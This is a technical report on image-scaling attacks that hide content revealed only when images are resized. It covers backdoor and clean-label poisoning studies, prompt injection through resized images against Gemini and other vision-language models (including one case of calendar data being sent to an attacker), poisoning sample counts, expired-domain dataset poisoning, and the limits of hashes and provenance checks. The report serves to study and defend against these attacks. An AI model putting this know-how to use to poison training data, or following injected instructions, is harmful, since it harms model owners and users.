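Many developers never call these resizing functions themselves. Models on Hugging Face, a widely used model-sharing site, usually come with an image processor, a program that prepares pictures for that model. Its settings fix the output size and the resizing method. Exposure therefore varies by model, and an attacker who can download the model can read its settings.

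Web-scale datasets add an earlier resizing step. img2dataset, a tool that downloads pictures from long lists of web addresses, can shrink each picture before saving it. If a team trains on the saved copies, the attacker has to target the size and resizing method that img2dataset used. The later resize to the model's input size may shrink the picture too little to hide anything. Going from 256 pixels to 224, for example, is a ratio of only 1.14. Different teams can download the same list at different sizes, so an altered picture may work against only some of the copies. Someone who receives only the resized copies can't tell from the model's code how the collector made them.

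### What an attack on training requires

The picture has to be large compared with the model's input. In a user study by Quiring and colleagues, most attack images aimed at OpenCV and TensorFlow went unnoticed once their sides were more than 5 times as long as the input's. The shorter side must therefore be more than 1,120 pixels for a model that takes 224 by 224 pixels, 1,495 for an input of 299, and 2,560 for an input of 512. A 12-megapixel phone photograph, at 4,032 by 3,024, is large enough for all three. A web picture 640 pixels high is only 2.9 times the height of a 224-pixel input. That leaves much less room to hide a whole picture, though a small trigger needs less room.

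The attacker also has to know the resizing method and output size, which may depend on the picture. If a developer gives torchvision's Resize a single number, it scales the shorter side to that length and keeps the proportions. With a setting of 224, a picture of 1,600 by 1,200 pixels shrinks to roughly 299 by 224, and many programs then crop a square from the middle. The attacker can account for both steps because neither is random.

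An attacker's knowledge of the resizing settings becomes less reliable over time. A picture planted on a website may wait months or years before anyone trains on it, and the developer may update the library before then. A tensor pipeline that moved from torchvision 0.16 to 0.17 would have begun smoothing pictures that it previously sampled sparsely, even if the team hadn't changed its own code. This uncertainty affects an outsider far more than an insider who can see the current settings.

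The altered file also has to reach the resizing step intact. JPEG divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and usually rounds the fine ones most heavily. The isolated dots of an image-scaling attack are mostly fine pattern, so strong compression spreads them into their neighbours and pulls the sampled pixels back toward the original picture. Light compression may leave most of the hidden picture in place. Websites that accept uploads often recompress pictures and also shrink them, and shrinking moves the planted pixels off the sampling grid.

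Quiring and colleagues didn't test recompression, so their success rates apply to files that arrive unchanged. That is likely when an insider copies files straight into a training store or a public dataset distributes original files, but unlikely when pictures pass through a social network first.

### Random cropping and the sampling grid

The last requirement is that the sampling grid stays where the attacker expects it. To give a model more variety, training programs often crop a different random rectangle from a picture each time they use it. If they crop before resizing, the grid moves.

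Suppose an attacker has hidden a picture in an 896-by-896 image for nearest-neighbour scaling at a ratio of 4, so every fourth pixel in each direction carries it. The training program crops the image to a smaller rectangle, then shrinks that by 4. It reads the planted pixels only if the crop begins a multiple of four pixels from the expected position, both across and down, which has a one in 16 chance of happening. In the other 15 cases it misses every planted pixel, and the model receives a small version of the harmless source image.

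Crops that vary in size disrupt the attack more. If the program crops a 700 by 700 pixel square and shrinks it to 224 by 224, the ratio is 3.125. Most samples then miss the planted columns and rows, and about one pixel in 16 of the resized image comes from the hidden picture. The model receives the source image with wrong pixels scattered through it.

That may not make the attack harmless, because training uses each picture many times. If each fixed-size crop has a one-in-16 chance of showing part of the hidden picture, the model would see some part of it five or six times in 90 passes through the dataset, and the source image about 84 times. Whether so few exposures can install a backdoor probably depends on the number of altered pictures and the kind of poisoning. Quiring and colleagues did not test random crops, and no published experiment seems to have measured how random cropping affects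 image-scaling attacks, so the figures here come from the geometry alone.

Random cropping offers little protection unless it happens at full size, before the picture is shrunk. Some programs shrink a picture to slightly more than the input size and take the random crop from the small version. The grid then stays where the attacker planned it, and cropping only trims the edges of the hidden picture, though this could remove a trigger near the edge. The same holds for datasets that are shrunk once and stored, since every later crop comes from a picture that has already changed.

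Mirroring is a weaker obstacle to the attack. Many training programs flip half of their pictures left to right. If the resizer samples pixels symmetrically about the middle of the picture, as current TensorFlow does, the altered pixels still land on sampled positions after a flip, and the hidden picture appears in mirror image. TensorFlow 1.14 started sampling at the first pixel, so at a resizing ratio of 4, a flip before resizing would have moved the altered pixels off the sampled positions.

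### Tests on current multimodal systems

Recent work has mostly moved to vision-language models, which take images and text together. The hidden content is usually a written instruction for the model to follow, a technique called prompt injection. These studies test attacks on models that are already trained. None of them trained a model on altered images, so they don't measure poisoning, but some provide evidence about how current products shrink images.

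In August 2025 Trail of Bits reported successful attacks on the command-line tool, web interface and API for Google's Gemini, and on Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark. In the command-line attack, a user uploaded an ordinary-looking picture, and shrinking it revealed an instruction. The model then sent data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker's email address. This worked partly because the tool was set to approve every action through Zapier, a connected service, without asking the user.

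To find out how each product resized pictures, the researchers sent it test patterns such as checkerboards, concentric circles and slanted edges, and looked for the distortions typical of each method. The article shows that the attack was possible in these products and that sparse sampling was still in commercial use in 2025, years after researchers had described the problem. It gives no success rates, so it doesn't show how often the attack worked. Vertex AI Studio displayed the full-size picture to the user while the model received the small one, and a reviewer of training data faces the same mismatch. But Trail of Bits tested only users' uploads, and a company may prepare training pictures with different code.

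*Chameleon* (Zeeshan and Satti, December 2025) reports higher success rates, but they are harder to interpret. The attack program made small changes to large images, sent them to Gemini 2.5 Flash and used the responses to improve the next attempt, for up to 50 rounds. The test set contained 20 images of up to 4,368 by 4,368 pixels. One search method succeeded in 87 of 100 trials and another in 91. The abstract gives a success rate of 84.5%, compared with 32.1% for attacks that don't adapt, but neither figure appears in the detailed results.

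Zeeshan and Satti's attack also had nearly the same success rate, 86% to 92%, with every resizing method they used. If the attack depended on particular sampled pixels, its success should vary with the method. The similar rates suggest that at least some of the changes misled the model directly, as adversarial examples do, and the paper reports no comparison that would separate the two effects. It also reports no test with human viewers to support its claim that the changes were hard to see. The paper adds little to what Trail of Bits had already shown about resizing in current products.

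In a more exact study, *Certified Interface Aliases* (September 2026), Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues reversed the usual attack. They made pairs of pictures that differ visibly at full size but become identical, bit for bit, after resizing. In one pair, based on a mathematics problem, one picture has three marks and the other has two, but the model receives the same numbers for both.

Area scaling at a ratio of 2 shows the principle. If two neighbouring pixels in a block both have the value 100, an attacker can change them to 160 and 40 without changing their average. Bicubic scaling takes more care, but the researchers found a pattern for a ratio of 2: add 1, subtract 3, add 3 and subtract 1 across four neighbouring columns. With Pillow's widened bicubic kernel, the weights at this ratio are in the proportions −3, −9, 29, 111, 111, 29, −9, −3. When the window is centred on the pattern,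 the changes add up to

29 × 1 + 111 × (−3) + 111 × 3 + 29 × (−1) = 0

When the window moves two pixels along, they add up to

111 × 1 + 29 × (−3) + (−9) × 3 + (−3) × (−1) = 0

The other windows that touch the pattern also give zero. Multiplying the pattern by 20 makes the change easy to see at full size but still doesn't alter the small picture. The pattern doesn't cancel with a four-pixel bicubic kernel, which indicates that the processors in the study used antialiasing.

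The construction worked for all 45 pairs on three open models: 15 on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 10 on LLaVA-1.5-7B and 20 on VisualPRM-8B. None of 147 control attempts produced an exact match. Cakiroglu and colleagues then examined 20 bicubic configurations. They found that the method could produce pairs for the 17 with whole-number ratios and proved that it could not for the three with fractional ratios. None of the other kernels they tried ruled out such pairs at every ratio.

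The result means that an antialiased training pipeline can still lose something a reviewer sees. If the reviewer counts three marks and labels the picture "three", the model may have to learn that label from a resized picture with only two. An attacker could use this to make labels unreliable. However, the method can't plant a wolf or a trigger, because it is designed to leave the resized picture unchanged.

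Natural pictures are also rarely a suitable size. The researchers resized 200 benchmark pictures to make them eligible and got 48 exact pairs, only eight of which had clearly legible marks. The pattern also has to line up with the sampling grid, so a random crop that shifts it by one pixel breaks the match. The method doesn't work when a system passes pictures to the model at their original size, as some newer systems do.

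*Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (2026) describes a coarser way to hide instructions in images. An image generator blended letter shapes into textured scenes, such as foliage, woven cloth and reptile scales, so that the words became easier to read at a small size. The test set paired 30 instructions with 10 types of scene, for 300 cases. The researchers shrank each picture themselves and showed both sizes to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.5-Plus and Gemini 3 Flash. An attack succeeded if the model found the instruction only in the small picture.

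| Size after shrinking | Scaling ratio | Average success, four models |
|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 8 | 58.75% |
| 128 × 128 | 4 | 17.68% |
| 224 × 224 | 2.3 | 6.85% |
| 336 × 336 | 1.5 | 5.60% |

The effect was strong only at 64 by 64 pixels, a size the researchers chose as a stress test and didn't present as typical of products. At 224 by 224, which many training pipelines use, it nearly disappeared. The hidden words also had little effect on what AI agents did. When agents browsed web pages containing the pictures, about 4% of runs led to an action the attacker wanted, compared with about 2% of baseline runs.

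In a separate test on 100 pictures, the success rate was 67% with area scaling, 68% without it, and 69% with JPEG compression at quality 75 followed by area scaling. These results don't show that an ordinary image-scaling attack would survive the same treatment, because averaging or compressing a picture blends isolated altered pixels into their surroundings but preserves letters built from broad patches of light and dark. The hiding depends on how well a model reads large shapes at different sizes, so the attacker doesn't need to know the sampling grid. In principle, someone could plant such pictures in a training set without knowing how they would be resized, but the pipeline would have to shrink them very far. The study measured only whether already trained models could read the words.

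## What does a model learn from images altered in this way?

A model learns only from the resized images, so poison hidden in the full-size images should have the same effect as visible poison, as long as the hidden content survives until resizing. Few researchers have tested this by training a model. Quiring and Rieck began with small images, and later groups used road scenes and video.

### A black square in the corner

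Quiring and Rieck trained on 40,000 pictures from the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and set aside 10,000 for validation. They enlarged the pictures from 32 by 32 pixels to 256 by 256 with OpenCV's Lanczos method, and TensorFlow 1.13 shrank them back with bilinear scaling. They used different methods for the two steps because using the same one made the altered images unrealistically hard to detect. The scaling ratio was 8, so if TensorFlow 1.13 placed its windows as version 1.14 did, it read one pixel in 64.

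The trigger was a filled black square in the lower-left corner. The researchers stamped it on some training pictures, relabeled them as a target class and trained a small network. They stamped the square on test pictures from the other nine classes and counted how many the network assigned to the target. They repeated this with each of the ten classes as the target and averaged the results. With 5% of the training data altered, or about 2,000 pictures, the attack succeeded almost every time. Accuracy on unmarked pictures hardly changed.

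Quiring and Rieck then used resizing to hide the square. In one version, they trained the model on openly marked pictures and hid the square only in the pictures they gave the trained model. In the other, they also hid it in the training pictures. The success rate was the same in both versions. This is to be expected, because the attack's tolerance (ε = 1) kept each pixel value in a shrunken picture within 1 of its value in an openly marked one.

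The hiding was imperfect. Black contrasts sharply with most backgrounds, and the altered pixels left a patch of noise in the corner of the full-size picture. Quiring and Rieck thought a reviewer would probably miss the noise in a quick check, but the changed labels also remained visible.

An attacker can make the label look correct by hiding a different picture inside the file. *Decamouflage* (2020), which is mainly about detection, describes how this could work against face recognition. The attacker adds black-framed glasses to pictures of Alice and Bob, then hides those pictures inside photographs of the system's administrator. Each file shows the administrator and is labelled with the administrator's name. After resizing, the model receives Alice or Bob in black-framed glasses with that same label, and it learns to associate the glasses with the administrator.

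Once the model is running, the attacker can simply wear the glasses. Reviewers examine training files, but a camera at a door or on a car usually sends its frames straight to the model. Resizing an ordinary photograph also preserves large objects, so the attacker no longer needs to know the resizing method. The trigger must still look enough like its training version despite changes in angle, distance and light. Quiring and Rieck worked only with digital pictures and didn't test this.

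### A faint dog in many cats

The clean-label attack uses the blend introduced earlier, which adds a faint copy of one photograph, Z, to pictures X from the class the attacker wants the model to give it:

X′ = α · Z + (1 − α) · X

With α at 0.3, as in the experiment, a light brown pixel (180, 120, 60) in the cat picture and a dark blue-grey pixel (40, 60, 80) in the dog picture blend into a duller brown (138, 102, 66). Subtracting X from both sides of the formula gives X′ − X = α · (Z − X), so blending can change a value by at most 0.3 × 255, or about 77, while the black square can change one by up to 255.

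This difference matters more after the attacker hides the blend. If one pixel in 64 carries the change, lowering its red value by 42 lowers the block's average by only 0.7, while turning a pixel with a value of 200 black lowers it by about 3. Quiring and Rieck found that the hidden blend was unnoticeable even on close inspection, but the hidden square left visible noise. They concluded that resizing helps an attacker most when the poison is weak and spread over a large area.

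Every label in this attack is correct, yet the model learns something false about Z. A very simple model shows why. Suppose it scores a picture as "cat" by multiplying each pixel by a weight and adding up the results, with pixel values measured from their average so that they can be positive or negative. When the model trains on an altered cat picture, it adds a small multiple, η, of that picture to its weights. The cat score of the dog photograph then changes by

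η · (X′ · Z) = η · (0.3 ‖Z‖² + 0.7 X · Z)

Here X · Z is the sum of the products of matching pixels, and ‖Z‖² is the same sum for Z with itself. The term 0.3 ‖Z‖² is positive for every altered picture, because they all contain the same dog. The other term depends on how much each cat resembles the dog, so it varies in size and sign and partly cancels out over many cats. The positive term raises the dog's cat score with each altered picture, so the effect accumulates over fifty of them. Correctly labelled dogs in the training set lower the score, but none of them is this particular photograph. Real networks aren't this simple, so the formula explains the direction of the effect but can't predict its size.

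Quiring and Rieck tested 50 random pairs of classes, with a random photograph as Z for each. The attack succeeded more often when more pictures were altered, as it had in the original work by Shafahi and colleagues. Hiding the blend reduced success only slightly, as did also weakening the blend in very dark or strongly coloured pictures to try to evade detectors.

### What hiding adds to a poison

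Resizing hides the poison but has no separate effect on training. The network receives nearly the same numbers whether the attacker hid the square or left it in view, so a poisoning method that fails when the poison is visible will also fail when it is hidden. For the same reason, research on data poisoning without resizing indicates what a hidden poison would do if it reached the model intact.

However, hiding the poison lets an attacker make it stronger. An α of 0.3 is a compromise, since a stronger blend would teach the model more but be easier to see. If resizing hides the blend, the attacker could raise α to 0.5 or replace the whole picture, as in the face-recognition example. Quiring and Rieck didn't report results for stronger blends.

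Their success rates may not carry over to larger systems. They used tiny pictures and a simple network, and they didn't try to optimise the trigger. They say the backdoor needed so many altered pictures because the trigger wasn't optimised. Other poisoning methods can be substituted, because the resizing attack doesn't depend on the kind of poison it hides.

The enlarged pictures are a weaker part of the experiment. Stretching a 32-by-32 picture to 256 by 256 adds no real detail, so its surfaces are smoother than those in a photograph taken at that size, and isolated altered pixels may be easier to see. However, the ratio of 8 helped the attacker, since a model with a 224-pixel input would need pictures 1,792 pixels wide to match it.

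### Traffic cones and lane markings

*Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2022) applied the attack to models that find lane boundaries on a road. These models return lines instead of class labels, and annotators draw the correct lines on each training picture. The trigger was two traffic cones close together in the next lane, one upright and one on its side.

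To hide the trigger, the researchers took a picture of a road that turned right, with correctly drawn lines, and altered it so that shrinking it produced a picture of a road that turned left, with the two cones in view. The annotation still described a right turn. A model trained on such pictures learned to report a right turn when it saw the cones on a left-hand bend. The researchers also built a version with left and right swapped.

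The training set was a public collection of 3,626 road images, and the researchers made the altered images from 100 left-turn and 100 right-turn images. They measured the angle between the direction the car should take and the direction implied by the model's lines. The table gives the average angle for 50 test images showing the cones. Where a clean model has two values, the first is for left turns and the second is for right turns.

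| Model | Resizing method | Clean model | Backdoored, left turn read as right | Backdoored, right turn read as left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | OpenCV bicubic | 1.1°, 1.1° | 26.8° | 34.9° |
| LaneATT | OpenCV bicubic | 0.9°, 0.8° | 21.3° | 22.4° |
| UltraFast | Pillow bilinear | 0.9°, 0.7° | 30.3° | 23.3° |
| PolyLaneNet | OpenCV bicubic | 4.3°, 4.1° | 21.5° | 21.3° |

On images without cones, the clean and backdoored models differed by at most 0.2 degrees. Han and colleagues also ran the attack on two unmanned vehicles. In one test, the cones caused a vehicle to mistake a right turn for a left turn, and it drove left into the trees beside the road. The road tests support the claim that a trigger hidden in training can later work as a physical object, but they are demonstrations without success rates.

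The UltraFast result calls for some caution, because Pillow's wider bilinear window usually forces an attacker to damage the source picture badly. The angles show that the hidden road scene reached the model, but the driving results can't establish whether a reviewer would have missed it in the full-size picture.

Han and colleagues also suggest that an attacker who doesn't know the resizing method can prepare a set of images for each common method and plant them all, since only the matching set has to work. Of the 21 open-source lane models they checked, ten used Pillow's bilinear method and seven used OpenCV's bicubic, so a few sets would cover most of them.

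### A T-shirt that hides its wearer

Object detectors draw a labeled box around each object in a picture, which makes them harder to poison without visible errors. *TransCAB* (2022) describes a backdoor that makes a detector overlook anyone wearing a particular blue T-shirt with a cartoon bear on it. The researchers photographed a person in the T-shirt, then used an editing tool to remove the person and fill in the background. They used the edited scene as the source image and the original photograph as the target. Even if an annotator correctly boxes everything in the full-size file, the person reappears without a box after resizing, and the detector learns to treat the wearer as background.

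The test used 16 videos with 10,798 frames. With 20 altered pictures in a training set of 14,041 (0.14%), the YOLOv4 detector missed the wearer more than 80% of the time. The success rate depended heavily on which pictures were used, with one random set of 20 giving 59% and another 94%. The weaker set had more people with their backs to the camera, which hid the bear. When the researchers chose mostly front-facing people and spread them evenly over the scenes, three sets averaged 90%, 94% and 91%. The 94% average matches the best random set's result to two decimal places, so it may come from the same pictures. Results for individual videos ranged from 52% to 100%.

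The number of altered pictures needed also depended on the detector. A set built for YOLOv4 worked on YOLOv3 86% of the time, but a set that worked 95% of the time on YOLOv4 worked only 36% of the time on CenterNet, even though both detectors took the same input size. The attack succeeded on CenterNet 84% of the time with about 28 well-chosen pictures and 98% of the time with about 70 random ones.

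A second version of the attack made the detector label the wearer as a dining table. The source image for this version had a correctly boxed table where the person stood in the target image. Faster R-CNN made the mistake about 93% of the time after training on 20 altered pictures, but CenterNet made it less than 80% of the time even with 0.5% of the data altered. According to *TransCAB*, detectors such as CenterNet and YOLO train on far more background patches than object patches. A person without a box appears in many of those background patches, while a person mislabelled as a table appears only in the scarcer object patches.

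The researchers also tried hiding the T-shirt picture in an unrelated scene. The dining-table attack then failed almost completely, because the table's box no longer fell on the person. The model still failed to detect the wearer, but it also missed other people and objects such as bicycles, which an owner would probably notice. The attack therefore needs both a hidden picture and an approved label or box that trains the model to make the intended error once resizing reveals that picture.

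The backdoor survived training that included random flips, colour changes and rescaling. The same researchers found that shrinking a picture to a random intermediate size before the fixed resize destroys the hidden content, so the random rescaling in training probably came after the fixed resize or left many pictures unaffected.

### Vision-language models

No published experiment appears to have trained a vision-language model on images altered to change when resized, but research on ordinary image poisoning gives some idea of what such a model would learn.

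*BackdoorVLM* (2025) compared twelve attacks on two open models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The researchers fine-tuned them on 20,000 clean examples with about 1% poisoned ones. One goal was to make the model refuse to answer whenever the trigger appeared. A small patch like the one in *BadNets* never worked on LLaVA and worked 5.2% of the time on Qwen. A pattern blended into the whole image worked 97.3% of the time on LLaVA and 64.3% on Qwen. Written triggers in the user's question worked almost every time on both.

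Blends are also the easiest to hide through resizing, so an attacker could benefit from combining the two. But the training examples also contain the model's intended answer as text, so a reviewer who reads them could still notice an unexplained refusal. The attack would be harder to spot if the answer matched the full-size picture. One goal in *BackdoorVLM* was to make the model describe every triggered image as if it were one particular picture. An attacker could hide various triggered images inside copies of that picture, and every description would then look correct to a reviewer. Nobody seems to have tested this.

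Poisoning at a lower rate may fail. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that three kinds of image trigger had no effect on a LLaVA model with 7 billion parameters when 0.1% of the training data was poisoned. At that rate, hiding the images more effectively wouldn't help the attacker.

### How many images an attacker needs

Later image attacks needed far less than the 5% in Quiring and Rieck's backdoor experiment. In *Checkerboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) poisoned CIFAR-10 with 20 correctly labelled pictures, or 0.04% of the training set, and reached a success rate of up to 95.72%. The trigger was a faint checkerboard that alternated from pixel to pixel and changed each value by at most 10 on the 255-point scale. They derived the pattern mathematically to stand out from the way neighbouring pixels normally vary in photographs.

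The trigger used by Yang and colleagues illustrates what resizing could add to an attack, although they didn't use image scaling themselves. A checkerboard this fine, drawn on a large photograph, would disappear when the photograph was shrunk by averaging, because the light and dark pixels would cancel out. An attacker who controls the shrunken picture could place the pattern directly at the model's input size, and the small changes would be easy to hide in the full-size file.

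Attacks on image-text models such as CLIP, which learn to match pictures with captions, can require even fewer poisoned samples. *Semantic Shield* (2024) cites a 2022 result by Carlini and Terzis in which an attack succeeded with three poisoned samples among 3 million.

The number of poisoned images an attacker needs also depends on the strength of the trigger. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) worked out this trade-off for a simplified network. An attacker who uses a hundredth as many poisoned samples needs a trigger ten times as strong if the network can't adapt its internal features during training, but only about 3.2 times as strong if it can, as modern networks do. In tests on three sets of small images, including CIFAR-10, a weaker trigger was also enough against networks that adapted their features, at every poisoning rate. The theory assumes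 changed labels and idealised data, but it suggests that an attacker who hides the trigger, and so doesn't have to keep it faint, may be able to plant fewer images.

*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves that a single poisoned sample can be enough to backdoor a model under certain conditions. The proof shows that this is mathematically possible but gives no estimate for a production vision model.

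In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied poisoned text rather than images. They trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data. The attack failed with 100 documents. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor.

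Poisoned captions follow a similar pattern. *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) altered only the text in CLIP's training data. The attack's success rose with the number of poisoned captions and levelled off at 35 poisoned captions per target image.

The figure of 250 documents can't be applied to pictures, because Souly and colleagues tested only text, and the *BackdoorVLM* results show that written triggers can work at a poisoning rate where image patches fail. The image results also don't suggest a constant number. Yang and colleagues needed 20 poisoned pictures for CIFAR-10. The training set for IN-100, a set of larger photographs, is only about 2.6 times as large, but they used 520 poisoned pictures, 26 times as many, and a stronger trigger to get just over 83% success.

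## Why do data supply-chain checks miss these images?

A few dozen altered pictures can be enough to plant a backdoor, but an attacker still has to get them into someone's training set. Supply-chain checks are supposed to prevent this by comparing a file with an earlier record of it or tracing it to a named source. If the attacker altered the picture before anyone made the first record, the poisoned file matches an accurate record.

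### Ways into a training set

An attacker can publish altered pictures on a website and wait for a crawler to collect them. The attacker controls each picture and its caption, but can't be sure any particular dataset will include them. Uploading to a photo-sharing site or a public dataset may make inclusion more likely, although sites that recompress or shrink uploads can destroy the hidden content.

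Contractors and employees have more direct access. A contractor who labels a folder of photographs has a chance to change both the photographs and the labels. An employee can also look up the resizing settings. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a memorandum from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, lists labelling pipelines, insiders, web scraping and public datasets among the routes for poisoning. It also notes that poisoning doesn't always require a break-in, because an attacker may only need to leave material where a future system is likely to collect it.

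### Buying the addresses in a dataset

Many of the largest public image datasets are lists of web addresses rather than collections of pictures. LAION-5B, for example, lists five billion addresses with captions. Its pictures would fill several hundred terabytes, and copyright and privacy concerns also discourage maintainers from distributing copies. Each team therefore downloads the pictures itself, sometimes years after the maintainer compiled the list. By then some website owners have stopped paying for their domain names, and anyone can buy those names and put new pictures at the old addresses. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and a later user see different content at the same address.

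The researchers used two data centres to look up every domain in ten datasets, once in May 2022 and again in August. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups found no record of it. They then calculated what share of each dataset an attacker could control for $1,000 by buying the domains with the most images per dollar first. The table gives their minimum figures for six of the datasets. The last column is that share multiplied by the size of the dataset.

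| Dataset | Released | Share on expired domains | Share an attacker could buy for $1,000 | Approximate number of pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 190 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 610 |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 1.04% | 0.08% | 2,600 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | 0.05% | 204,000 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 0.29% | 0.01% | 232,000 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | 0.10% | 747,000 |

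At 2023 prices, $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 pictures. Older datasets generally had more expired domains, but new ones could be exposed too. COYO-700M came out during the study, and on its release day an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000. Its maintainers had spent nearly a year collecting it, so some of the domains they collected first had time to expire.

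To find out whether anyone still downloaded these datasets, Carlini and colleagues bought six domains from each and logged the requests. Conceptual Captions 3M had at least 29 downloads a month and LAION-400M at least ten. In all, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. Their servers returned only a "not found" error, so they didn't poison any. Hershkovitz lists "Wikipedia and LAION Attacks (2023)", apparently this work, among real-world poisoning cases, but it was a feasibility study.

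Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that someone had already used the method, and found none. For LAION-400M, they could compare pictures only through CLIP embeddings, which are numerical summaries that a model computes from a shrunken copy. A picture altered to target a different size or resizing method might have almost the same embedding as the original, so the search could have missed an image-scaling attack. Their search of Conceptual Captions 3M was stricter, because they had the original files and could detect any change, but it covered only domains that hosted more than ten pictures.

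Someone who buys a domain can replace the pictures it hosts but can't change their captions in the published list. Carlini and colleagues tested whether this was enough by training a CLIP-type model on a local copy of LAION-400M in which they had replaced 1,000 pictures. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time. Anyone who opened the replacement files could have seen their content. With an image-scaling attack, the full-size picture could match its caption, and the attacker could serve a much larger file than the original to make the hidden picture easier to conceal. The attacker would still have to guess how each team resizes its downloads.

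### What a hash proves

The usual defence against a replaced file is a cryptographic hash. A function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 64-character code. Changing a single pixel value gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same code. The dataset's maintainer publishes the code for each picture, and anyone who downloads the picture recomputes the code and checks that it matches.

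A much simpler calculation than SHA-256 shows what this protects. It multiplies each pixel value by its position in the row, adds the results, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 997. For the earlier row of eight pixels with the value 200, the total is 7,200 and the remainder is 221. When an attacker sets the first and fifth pixels to 0 so that the row shrinks to solid black, the total becomes 6,000 and the remainder becomes 18.

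Suppose the maintainer downloads the untouched row and publishes its code, 221. An attacker then buys the domain and puts the altered row at the same address. The next team to download it computes a code of 18, sees that it doesn't match, and discards the file. The check works even if the two versions look the same to a person, and the team doesn't need to know anything about resizing.

Now suppose the attacker owned the website from the start and published the altered row before the maintainer visited. The maintainer downloads that row, then computes and publishes 18. Every later team also computes 18 and accepts the file. Each team's software then shrinks the row, and the model trains on black pixels. If someone later put the untouched row at that address, teams would compute 221 and reject the harmless version.

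A hash proves that a file hasn't changed since someone computed the hash. Carlini and colleagues recommend hashes on the explicit condition that the maintainer computes them before any attack, and they also assume that nobody has poisoned the index.

### What dataset maintainers have changed

After Carlini and colleagues warned them, the maintainers of six datasets began publishing SHA-256 hashes of the images: Conceptual Captions 3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. The researchers also added an optional hash check to img2dataset, the tool that made about three-quarters of the requests to the researchers' domains. A later revision of the paper lists three datasets that were released after the first version and still lacked hashes: MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC.

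Adding hashes to an old dataset protects only the version the maintainer has at that point. According to Carlini and colleagues, nobody saved the original files of LAION-400M, so its hashes probably come from a later download. About five months after the dataset's release, they found that 175 million of its pictures, or 43%, no longer closely matched the originals. They examined a sample of the affected domains and found nothing malicious. But if an attacker had altered a picture before the download used for hashing, the altered version would pass the hash check.

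A published hash also gives no protection if the download script doesn't check it. PubFig and FaceScrub included hashes before the study, but only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset checked them. LAION-5B's earlier hashes covered the web addresses and captions, so they could reveal edits to the list but couldn't detect a new picture at an old address.

Strict checking can also remove much of a team's data. Of the 3.3 million pictures in the 2018 copy of Conceptual Captions, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A team that enforced the check would have discarded 62% of the pictures it could still download. Many of these mismatches are harmless, since websites routinely recompress pictures, crop them or replace them with sharper copies.

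A perceptual hash would keep more of the data than an exact hash, because it changes little when a picture still looks much the same. COYO-700M comes with perceptual hashes, but Carlini and colleagues advise against relying on them, since an attacker can design a poisoned picture to match the expected hash. An image-scaling attack might match without any extra work, because the altered picture already closely resembles the original. Whether it matches would depend partly on how the hashing software shrinks the picture. A team that replaces exact hashes with perceptual ones may lose its protection against pictures altered after the maintainer hashed them.

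### Signed datasets

Someone who can change both the pictures and the list of hashes can make them match again. A digital signature on the list prevents this. The maintainer signs the list with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature proves that the holder of the secret key approved this exact list. An employee without the key who later alters a picture can recalculate its hash but can't sign the new list.

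The signature doesn't show that the signer looked at the pictures, at full size or after resizing. In the example with the attacker's own website, the maintainer would sign a list containing the code 18, and the signature would be valid.

Carlini and colleagues suggest adding a public log of dataset indexes and hashes, similar to the logs browsers use to expose fraudulent website certificates. The log would prevent a compromised maintainer from secretly giving one customer a different list. But if the altered picture is in the list everyone receives, the log will show nothing unusual.

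### Provenance records

A provenance record describes where a file came from and what has happened to it since. It might give the web address, the collection date, the person or program that collected the file, and any later edits. An attacker who publishes altered pictures on his own website doesn't need to falsify any of this. The record correctly gives the site and the date, and a newly registered site may have no bad reputation to raise suspicion.

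A record would be stronger if the camera signed each photograph when it was taken. The trusted hash would then date from before the attacker had the picture, and any later change to the file would break the signature. However, ordinary recompression would also break it, so the team would again have to choose between strict checking and keeping most of its data.

Records of a file's history tend to be most useful against this attack if they continue into training, because a record that ends when the file reaches storage leaves out the resizing step. If the team also records the resizing library, its version, the resizing method and the output size, a reviewer can later reproduce the image that the model received. Recording these settings doesn't detect an alteration, but without them a reviewer can't be sure which resized image to inspect.

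### Software and dataset bills of materials

A software bill of materials lists the components in a program and their versions. It can help a team find out whether its resizing step is exposed, for example by showing whether the pipeline still uses a torchvision version older than 0.17. It doesn't usually show how the team's own code calls the library, so it can't rule out nearest-neighbour scaling or a setting that turns antialiasing off. Even a genuine copy of OpenCV can produce a picture of a wolf when it resizes an attacker's picture of a sheep.

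A dataset bill of materials lists the datasets that a developer says went into a model, typically with their sources, versions and hashes. The hashes let someone else confirm that they have the same files, but the list doesn't show what the images look like after resizing. If two teams use the same poisoned dataset, their entries for it will match, so comparing the lists won't reveal the poisoning.

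### Vendor audits

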